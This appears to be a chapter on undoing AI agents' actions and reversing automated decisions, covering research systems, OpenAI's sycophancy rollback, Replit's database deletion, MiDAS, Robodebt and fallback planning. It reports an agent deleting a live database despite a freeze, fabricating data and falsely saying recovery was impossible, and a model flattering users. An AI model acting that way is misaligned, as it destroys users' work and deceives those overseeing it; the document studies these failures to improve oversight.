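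The hotel can refund the guest's $300, but both entries may stay on the card statement, and if the charge overdrew a bank account, the refund won't cover the bank's fee. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund does not prove that the consequences are limited. At 10:20 the hotel may still be able to cancel the charge before it settles, which would leave less to repair.

A saga would normally run the compensations in reverse order, starting with the refund and ending with the booking. The hotel should probably send the correction email last, because the guest needs to know whether the room is still free and when the money will arrive.

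### Undo systems built for AI agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early design for AI agents, based on the argument that people find it easier to check the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. The design offers two kinds of undo for databases. In one, a language model writes a reversing command along with the original, and the software tries both on a small test copy. Other users can carry on working, but the reversing command may be wrong. In the other, the database holds the change open until the user accepts it, which guarantees that the user can undo it but slows the system. For actions without an undo, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's access. The paper gives no test figures for the design.

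*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents of the same name that repairs faults in cloud computing systems. Before each attempted repair, STRATUS saves the system's state and calculates a severity score from the alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score rises or the system crashes, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

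To measure the value of undo, the researchers ran three versions on the same 13 repair problems, all using the GPT-4o model.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |

Retrying helped STRATUS very little unless it first undid the failed attempt, because each failure left a worse starting point for the next. The test covered only 13 problems, but the difference was large. On another set of tests, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. That result is less impressive because in eight problems it relied on the fault disappearing when it restarted the failing component, and many real faults would survive a restart.

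STRATUS guarantees that the severity score never ends up higher than it started, provided that the undo works perfectly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when commands affect outside parties. The score can also rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, it doubles from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back, and a rise like that would affect customers. The guarantee covers only what the score measures, so an agent could delete old customer records without triggering an alert and still satisfy it.

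Newer systems try to undo an agent's changes to its own computer and to outside services together. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone restores only the local files, the report disappears but the changes to the database remain. Planarian takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and records a compensating action for each supported change to a remote service. A rollback uses both. In tests on system and database administration, this made tasks take 1% to 3% longer. The paper's headline claim, that the quality of the agent's work improved by up to 15 times, comes from a Mario video game in which the agent could return to earlier points and try again.

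*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the compensating actions still have to exist and work. *POLAR* (2026) proposes working out the recovery path early enough for people to examine it before the agent acts.

Few agent systems can undo their actions yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works included any form of rollback, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the area where working systems fall furthest short of its design. A company buying an agent should therefore ask the vendor to demonstrate the undo function on the company's own software.

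### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the launch process had no test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. Small trials are normally a sensible precaution, but this one measured whether users were pleased, which a flattering model does well on.

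| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | OpenAI releases the update to all users. |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Staff monitor usage and feedback, and conclude by Sunday that the model is not behaving as intended. |
| Late on Sunday 27 | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. |
| Monday 28 | The full rollback begins. It takes about 24 hours. |

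The rollback ended roughly five days after the release began, but the restoration itself took only one day. OpenAI spent a full day on it to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Changing the instructions was a good interim measure because it was much faster and reduced the harm during the restoration.

The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback and fresher data, so rolling it back removed whatever was useful in them along with the flattery. Restoring the old model also could not undo conversations that people had already had. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a weekend exposed many people to the update. OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block future launches is therefore more valuable than a faster rollback would be, if the company keeps that promise under commercial pressure.

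### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes, and that it fabricated reports and user data. The database held thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware.

When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback included database changes.

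If a user had believed the agent, they might have started rebuilding the data by hand or waited until the backups expired. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the error, reporting that Lemkin had no ability to roll back the changes, though it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had backups. To find out what they can recover after an incident, people should check the storage system or ask the company that runs it, and never rely on the agent that caused the damage.

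The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it works even when the agent disregards the user's instructions.

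### Approval before irreversible actions

If people can undo an action cheaply, a company can let the agent go ahead and correct the occasional mistake. If nobody can undo it, the only chance to prevent the harm comes before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi, who work at a small Singapore company, turn this into a scale:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act alone |
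| R1 | Restorable | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without approval |

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *H* the harm it then does, *u* the share of that harm that monitoring and undo would later remove, and *s* the share of wrong actions that an approver catches. Approval is worthwhile when

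*p* × *H* × (1 − *u*) × *s* > cost of one approval.

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong action does $500 of harm, and a human approver catches 80% of them at a cost of $2 per request. If a monitor flags 80% of the errors and undo removes 95% of the harm from those, then *u*, the share of harm removed by undo, is 0.76. Approval then prevents an average of $0.96 of harm per action, which is less than its $2 cost. If the action is irreversible, *u* is 0 and approval prevents an average of $4, which is more than its cost.

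This depends on approvers paying attention. If they caught 13.6% of wrong actions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused planted dangerous commands, approval would prevent only $0.68 of harm, even for irreversible actions. A company whose approvers miss that many should block irreversible actions or redesign them.

Software that asks people to approve an agent's actions can ask too often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs through software that asks for approval from class R2 upwards. In 1,209 harmless runs it would have asked 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a question. In all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible, the software would have asked before that action. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would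 have done so in 18. The software would have asked in the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak information.

The classifications are also uncertain. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. The same action can also fall into different classes on different machines. For example, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in the Chromium and Firefox browsers tested, but not in Safari. Their software therefore treats any action it does not recognise as irreversible, which is safe but increases the number of requests.

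Companies can reduce that number by making more actions reversible. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives a monitor time to flag them and a person time to cancel them. Moving files to a backup instead of deleting them also leaves time to undo the action. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes setting money aside in advance to reimburse limited losses, but still requires approval or an outright block for leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging reversibility by an action's consequences, because restoring a file on one computer does not recall software that the company has already released.

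### Checks before restarting

An agent restored to an earlier point may repeat its actions. If the hotel restores its agent to the state saved at 9:59 pm, the agent will find the same late guest and may charge the card again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that several systems published in 2026 have exposed this problem, which arises when the saved state does not record which actions have already taken effect outside the agent. A common protection is to give every payment a unique number, so that the payment service ignores a second request with the same number. This works only if the restored agent reuses the original number.

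The agent's memory can cause the opposite problem. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that an agent's memory may be out of date after a rollback. An agent that remembers correcting a booking may not check it again, even though the rollback undid the correction. Erasing the memory is easy, but then the agent also forgets what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together while keeping a separate memory of earlier attempts.

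Before approving a restart, the person responsible should be able to answer these questions:

- Has someone found the cause and removed it? OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within two days of the rebuilding of its server in July 2026.
- Did the stop reach every copy of the agent, along with the accounts, scheduled jobs and programs it created?
- Does the saved version date from before the first error, rather than from before the first alert?
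- Have staff listed every message, payment and change the agent made outside the system, and corrected what they can?
- Do the restored data still include other people's later work?
- Would the monitor catch the same problem again? Replaying the recorded incident is a quick test.

If nobody can find the cause, the company may still have to restart a service that its customers need. It can then withhold the permissions involved in the incident and require approval for actions that the agent used to take alone. It can also give the agent a small share of the work at first and decide in advance what will trigger another stop. The hotel, for example, could let the agent answer questions about bookings while staff handle all cancellations and charges.

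## Reversing decisions already made about people

Repairing a faulty system protects people it deals with later, but the decisions it has already made stay in force. If a benefits agency's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, they still owe the penalties after engineers correct the program, and a debt collector or tax office may still have a copy of the accusation. Someone has to find each case, decide it again, and undo the consequences.

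Attempts to reverse decisions made by two government systems, one in Michigan and one in Australia, are well documented. Both systems followed simple rules and were much cruder than modern AI, but an organisation that had to reverse an AI agent's decisions would face the same work.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", the software flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided the case using a tree of fixed rules, issued a notice of fraud and started collecting the money. Collection included intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages. MiDAS automatically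 made a fraud finding if claimants did not return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to a 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw.

The evidence was often poor. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked while claiming.

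The agency did not stop the automatic fraud decisions until August 2015, well after signs of trouble had appeared. A state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016) found that the backlog of appeals had passed 26,000 in April 2015. Judges had sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud.

The agency then re-examined its old cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings checked in the first round were wrong, which led a member of Congress to demand a review of all of them. The final results appeared in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

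| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages amount to about 44,000 reversals. Gilman writes in a law review article that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people without any human involvement, but investigators had handled more than a third of the reviewed cases. Those cases were reversed less often than the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, more than four in ten of the findings investigators had handled were reversed.

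Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversal removed the accusation and its penalty. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million in total, an average of about $470 per reversal.

Compensation took much longer. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action (State of Michigan, 2023). The court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*) that class members would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses".

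But few of the people affected were class members. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the agency first estimated that MiDAS had affected more than 40,000 people. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, so anyone whose money was first taken before then got nothing from the fund. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

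Ending automatic fraud decisions evidently did not fix how the agency collected debts, since it later faced a separate class action over money it had collected without following the proper process. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* reports that the settlement covers collections between March 2020 and April 2024. A judge was due to consider final approval on 24 April 2025, according to State of Michigan's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

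### Appeals and look-back reviews

An appeal starts with the affected person and reopens one case. In a look-back review, the organisation searches its own records for every decision that the same fault may have affected. Michigan used both. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%, and the look-back covered the 62,784 that nobody had appealed. Without the look-back, some 44,000 unsound findings would have remained in force.

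People who have been treated wrongly often do not appeal. They may never see the decision, not understand it, or find it easier to pay. Michigan's claimants faced further obstacles. In its *Opinion and Order*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised reports that the system gave accused people little or no notice and in many instances did not allow appeals.

American health insurance has a similar gap. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide public health insurance, mostly to older people. They require doctors to get approval in advance for some treatments, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed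 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals, about 380,000, succeeded at least in part. Nobody challenged 3.6 million of the denials.

Appeals succeeded less often in newer figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The lower rate doesn't show that their first decisions had improved, because it covers only six insurers, leaves out urgent requests and gives more weight to insurers with more members. The rule requires insurers to publish these percentages but doesn't require them to publish the number of appeals, so a rate of 90% could mean nine appeals out of ten or 90,000 out of 100,000.

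### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People are more likely to appeal a denial when they have a good case, so the 2024 figures don't show that about 80% of all denials were wrong. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable.

Even if every successful appeal exposed a wrong denial and every failed appeal confirmed a correct one, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. It depends on the denials that nobody appealed:

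share of denials that are wrong = (share appealed × share of appeals that succeed) / share of wrong denials that people appeal.

For 2024, the top of the fraction is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. Appeal statistics do not reveal the bottom.

| If people appeal this share of wrong denials | This share of all denials is wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 10% | 93% |

Investigators can get a better answer by re-examining a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appealed them. The US health department's Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Its coding experts and doctors examined 247 denials of advance approval from one week in June 2019, and estimated that 13% of such denials were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed some of these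 within three months, equal to 3% of all denials, so roughly three-quarters of the wrong denials still stood. The 13% estimate is open to dispute because Medicare's guidance did not make clear when insurers could apply stricter criteria of their own.

A high overturn rate is still a useful warning. In June 2024, patients and doctors appealed 18% of refusals of admission to a skilled nursing facility, and insurers overturned 95% of the refusals they appealed, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. When nearly every appeal succeeds, the organisation should review a sample of the unappealed refusals soon enough for the patients to benefit.

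The numbers are far larger under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives users a right to challenge an online platform's decision to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) states that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. In a blog analysis of the platforms' reports, Maynard puts the reversal rate for the second half of 2025 at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints.

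The difference may be weak evidence about moderation. The platforms report these figures themselves, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci found problems with the data from all eight of the large social media platforms they examined in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). Some platforms gave conflicting information in their two sets of official reports. Users also appeal for different reasons. Someone who knows that a post broke the rules may not appeal, while a business that has lost its account will probably appeal whether or not it broke them.

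### Successful appeals against Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an organisation may not correct a fault even after people win appeals. From 2015 to November 2019, the government compared people's welfare records with their tax records to find overpayments. It often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then lived on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

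Robodebt repeated Michigan's error with quarterly wages, but over a longer period. Staff used to ask employers for details before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, documented the warnings the government received about averaging. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the rulings and kept using averaging for everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised.

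The tribunal could cancel an individual debt but could not stop the scheme. Its first-level decisions were not published, so other recipients could not learn from them. Each ruling was in effect an alert about the whole system, but the officials who received it treated it as settling only one dispute. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month it conceded a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

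In May 2020 the government announced refunds for 470,000 debts. The following year, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million to the refunds. He estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants challenged the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. This would bring total payments, including the refunds, to about A$1.34 billion, almost 1.8 times what the government had collected.

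The Australian government could cancel and refund whole groups of debts without deciding whether each recipient had been overpaid, because averaging alone could not legally establish a debt. But Michigan's staff had to examine thousands of cases individually, since some claimants had committed fraud.

### Carrying out a reversal

The first step is to **find everyone affected by the fault**. Staff should search by the cause of the error, because the cases that raised an alert may be a small part of the total. The inspector general's report describes an insurer that investigated one wrongly refused physiotherapy payment and found that a programming fault might have affected 163 other claims.

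Such a search is possible only if the organisation has recorded which version of the software made each decision, what data it used and what any person contributed. MiDAS recorded some of this. The word "batch" beside a stage of a case meant the software had changed it automatically.

Staff should suspend enforcement before they start reviewing past decisions, because the review may take a long time. Michigan finished its review two years after ending automatic decisions. If a debt turns out to be valid, the agency can still collect it later. But if the agency takes a family's rent money for an invalid debt, the family may be evicted before the refund arrives. The suspension has to cover outside debt collectors and any tax refunds the agency has arranged to intercept.

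Next, people **decide each case again** from the evidence. This takes a lot of staff. At half an hour per case, reviewing Michigan's 62,784 cases would have occupied about 18 employees for a year. Reviewers should begin with those who are losing the most, such as people without an income.

Often the evidence no longer exists or someone else has it, so the organisation needs a rule for cases it cannot resolve. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a good one. If an employer did not supply weekly wages, the agency reversed the finding, so the missing evidence counted against the agency, which had made the accusation.

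The organisation must also **correct copied records**. A credit agency, another department or a different risk model may have received the false result and may keep using it after the original is corrected. Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell every recipient of personal data about a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. To comply, the organisation needs a list of who received what. Staff should check again after the next scheduled data transfer, since an old file can overwrite the correction. They should also remove the false results from any training data, or a new fraud detector may learn to flag the same kinds of people.

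To **repay or reinstate** someone, the organisation returns what it took, with interest and any fees, and restores the benefit or account. It should pay automatically wherever it knows the amount. Only 39% of eligible people filed claims in the first Michigan settlement, so a scheme that requires applications may leave most of the money unclaimed.

People then need a **notice** that explains what went wrong, what has changed, which other organisations have received the correction and how to dispute the new decision. A second audit of MiDAS, covered by FOX 17 (2016), found that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud. A vague letter about a reversal would repeat that mistake, and some recipients would reasonably suspect a scam.

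Finally, staff **feed the results back** to the people who run the system and its monitor. Recording a reason for every reversal makes this much more useful. Partway through its review of the cases that investigators had handled, Michigan published these reasons:

| Reason for reversal | Share | What it suggests changing |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% | The rule for calculating weekly income |
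| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | The effort to reach people before deciding |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | The deadline, or the handling of late documents |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | A check for overpayment before any fraud finding |
| A judge returned the case | 0.5% | The way staff respond to rulings |

The suggestions in the last column go beyond what the agency published. A monitor could have caught the largest group by flagging every fraud finding based on averaged wages.

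### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Unlike the AI Act's duty to assign overseers, which applies to the system as a whole, Article 22 gives the affected person an individual claim.

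The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company can have an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA produced a score and a lender refused the loan, so each could say that the automated decision was not its own. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

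In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests.

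The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in many more circumstances, though tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and an employee merely clicking "confirm" should not count as such involvement.

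The British approach prevents fewer automated decisions in advance and relies more on correcting them afterwards. This puts a heavier burden on people to complain, which most don't do. Neither version of the law expressly requires organisations to review past decisions when one complaint exposes a fault that other decisions share. The nearest equivalent is the GDPR's accuracy principle, also part of British law, which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. A regulator could argue that this principle requires an organisation that knows of a systematic error to look for the other people affected.

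### What a reviewer needs to reverse a decision

A reviewer first needs to see what the original decision was about. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes under the Digital Services Act, often cannot do this. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions made in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform did not provide the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. In the nearly 3,000 cases where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

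Users won 88% of their cases, counting default rulings, but this figure is a poor guide to how many decisions were reversed, because the centre's rulings are not binding and platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried them out. Users with suspended accounts fared worst. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of their disputes but received the relevant content in fewer than 150. In some cases the platform sent only the short description from the user's profile, which has no bearing on whether a post broke the rules.

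A reviewer needs the reason for the decision, the original data behind it and a way to obtain new facts, which usually means contacting the person affected. An investigator who saw only the evidence that misled the software, such as a Michigan claimant's averaged wages, could easily reach the same wrong conclusion as MiDAS. European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidance on Article 22, under which human involvement counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

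That authority has to extend to the consequences of a decision. If a reviewer can mark a debt as cancelled but cannot call off the debt collector, the claimant still has the same problem. Reviewers also need protection from targets that reward upholding decisions, and enough time to disagree, since confirming a decision is nearly always quicker than overturning it.

The Australian tribunal had most of this and still could not stop Robodebt, because nobody had to act on the pattern in its rulings. An organisation can set a fixed trigger that requires action. For example, three reversals for the same reason within a month could require it to suspend enforcement in similar cases and re-examine 100 randomly chosen decisions that nobody appealed. At half an hour each, this would take 50 hours. If the sample contained no errors, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of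 unappealed decisions were wrong. For the 40,195 decisions that MiDAS made alone, 3% would still be about 1,200 people.

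## Returning part of the work to manual handling

New cases keep arriving while staff correct old decisions. If the system is still unreliable for some of them, the organisation can hand those to people and leave the rest automated. This is less disruptive than a full shutdown, although the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to suspend a dangerous system altogether. A partial fallback works only if the organisation can tell which cases to hand over and still has people who can do the work.

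### Dividing the work into segments

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 5,000 claims a day. The insurer divides them into segments by type, such as storm damage, stolen phones and water leaks. Water leaks make up 8%, or 400 claims a day.

The insurer should define the segments before anything goes wrong, because it takes time to program the redirection and train people for each type of claim. Segments drawn during a crisis can also be misleading, because someone who searches last week's errors by region, age, amount and claim type will probably find a few groups that look unusually bad by chance.

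The software that redirects claims has to recognise a segment without relying on the part of the system that has failed. If the system misreads some leaks as storm damage, a rule that redirects every claim the system labels "leak" will miss the misread ones. It is safer to use the box that the customer ticked on the claim form.

Small segments make errors hard to measure. Suppose staff re-decide 100 randomly chosen claims a day, which is 500 in a working week, and find that the system got 10% of them wrong.

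| Group | Claims checked in a week | Errors found | Plausible range of the true error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 500 | 50 | 7.5% to 13% |
| A segment with 8% of claims | 40 | 4 | 3% to 24% |
| A segment with 2% of claims | 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |

The week's checks provide almost no information about the smallest segment. The insurer can combine several weeks of checks, but it will then find problems late. It can also check a larger share of cases in small segments where mistakes would be serious.

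Broad segments are easier to measure but overload staff. If home insurance makes up 40% of claims and the insurer treats it as a single segment, a fault in leak claims sends all 2,000 of its daily claims to people. At 15 minutes each, that takes 72 people, who spend four-fifths of their time on claims the system was handling well.

### Setting the trigger

Suppose the system normally gets 3% of claims wrong, and the insurer has 12 segments about the size of the leaks segment. The insurer could start a fallback when a segment's weekly sample of 40 claims contains a set number of errors.

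| Errors that trigger a fallback | Needless fallbacks across the 12 segments | Chance of catching a 10% error rate in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 a week | 78% |
| 4 | One every 3 weeks | 58% |
| 5 | One every 12 weeks | 37% |

None of these is very good, but a two-step trigger works better. After three errors, staff check another 100 claims from the segment the next day, and the fallback starts if at least seven are wrong. Needless fallbacks then occur about twice a year, and the insurer has a 69% chance of catching a 10% error rate in a given week. The extra checks take about 35 hours a week on average.

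Some events should trigger a return to manual handling the first time they happen, such as a wrong refusal that leaves a family without a habitable home, or the loss of a data source that the system needs for a whole segment.

The insurer should also know how often people get these claims wrong. If the system's error rate is 10% and people's is 4%, moving 400 claims a day to people prevents 24 wrong decisions and takes 100 hours of work, or about four hours for each mistake avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake costs a customer thousands of dollars, but not if it delays a $20 refund.

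### Handing over the cases

Once the fallback starts, new leak claims go straight to people. Claims that the system has already begun need more care:

| State of the claim | What staff do |
|---|---|
| The system has not started it | Move it to the manual queue. |
| The system has processed part of it | Start again from the customer's documents, ignoring the system's notes. |
| The system has decided it, but no letter or payment has gone out | Hold the decision until a person has checked it. |
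| The decision has taken effect | Leave it in force for now and add it to the list of past cases to review. |

The people taking over need to know which claims are theirs, what they may approve without asking, and what the fault looks like, so that they don't trust a faulty figure the system left in the file. Customers need a realistic estimate of the waiting time and a way to report that their case is urgent. The insurer should also tell them when the estimate changes, because they may already have booked a plumber based on the earlier date.

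### When the reserve is too small

At 15 minutes each, the 400 leak claims take 100 hours a day. A person with seven productive hours can decide 28 claims a day, so the insurer needs about 15 people. If it has a reserve of six, they decide 168 claims a day and the backlog grows by 232. After ten working days, 2,320 claims are waiting, which is almost 14 days of work for the six people. If they are out of practice and need 20 minutes per claim, they decide 126 a day and the backlog grows by 274. Waiting-time formulas such as Erlang C apply only when staff can keep up, so they can't be used here.

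The insurer can **prioritise**. If 100 of each day's claims are urgent, the six people can decide all of those the same day, along with 68 others. The backlog grows just as fast but contains only less urgent claims. After ten days, a new less urgent claim will wait about 34 working days, by which time it may have become urgent. Prioritising therefore works well only when the fallback is short.

Some organisations can slow or pause their intake of new work. A lender can stop accepting applications for a few days, and Waymo suspended its taxi service during the San Francisco blackout. An insurer can't control how many pipes leak, so if it accepts only 168 claims a day, the remaining customers still have to wait, but to submit their claims.

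But the insurer may be able to reduce the number of claims that need a person. Suppose the fault makes the system refuse valid claims but rarely approve invalid ones, and the system approves 70% of leak claims. The insurer could let the approvals stand and send people only the 120 refusals. These would take 30 hours, within the reserve's 42. The insurer must understand the fault first, so this may not be possible on the first day.

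The insurer can also **keep more people in reserve**. Nine more would cost $900,000 a year at $100,000 each. If the insurer needed them for ten days a year and they did nothing else, preventing the backlog of 2,320 claims would cost about $390 per claim. Training 15 people who normally do other work is much cheaper.

| Approach | Backlog after ten days | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Six people, oldest claims first | 2,320 | Urgent claims wait with the rest |
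| Six people, urgent claims first | 2,320 | Other new claims wait about 34 days |
| Six people, refusals only | None | The insurer pays some invalid claims |
| 15 people in permanent reserve | None | $900,000 more a year |
| 15 people borrowed from other work | None | Their usual work stops |

The insurer could combine these approaches by starting with urgent claims on the first day, borrowing staff on the second, and letting approvals stand once engineers understand the fault.

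### The UK air traffic control failure of 2023

People can sometimes take over an 8% segment, but they may manage only a small fraction of the work when a whole system fails. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes one such failure. On 28 August 2023, the software that processed flight plans for UK airspace stopped working. Although the software was conventional rather than AI, its operator, NATS (En Route), or NERL, had the same problem as a company whose AI system fails.

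The plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris included the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. All this took about 20 seconds.

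In busy periods the software typically processed 700 to 800 plans an hour, with peaks of about 900, while people could process about 60. NERL had seven terminals for entering plans by hand, enough for their usual purpose of correcting the few plans that the software rejected. Its second control centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but the staff there had no training in entering full plans.

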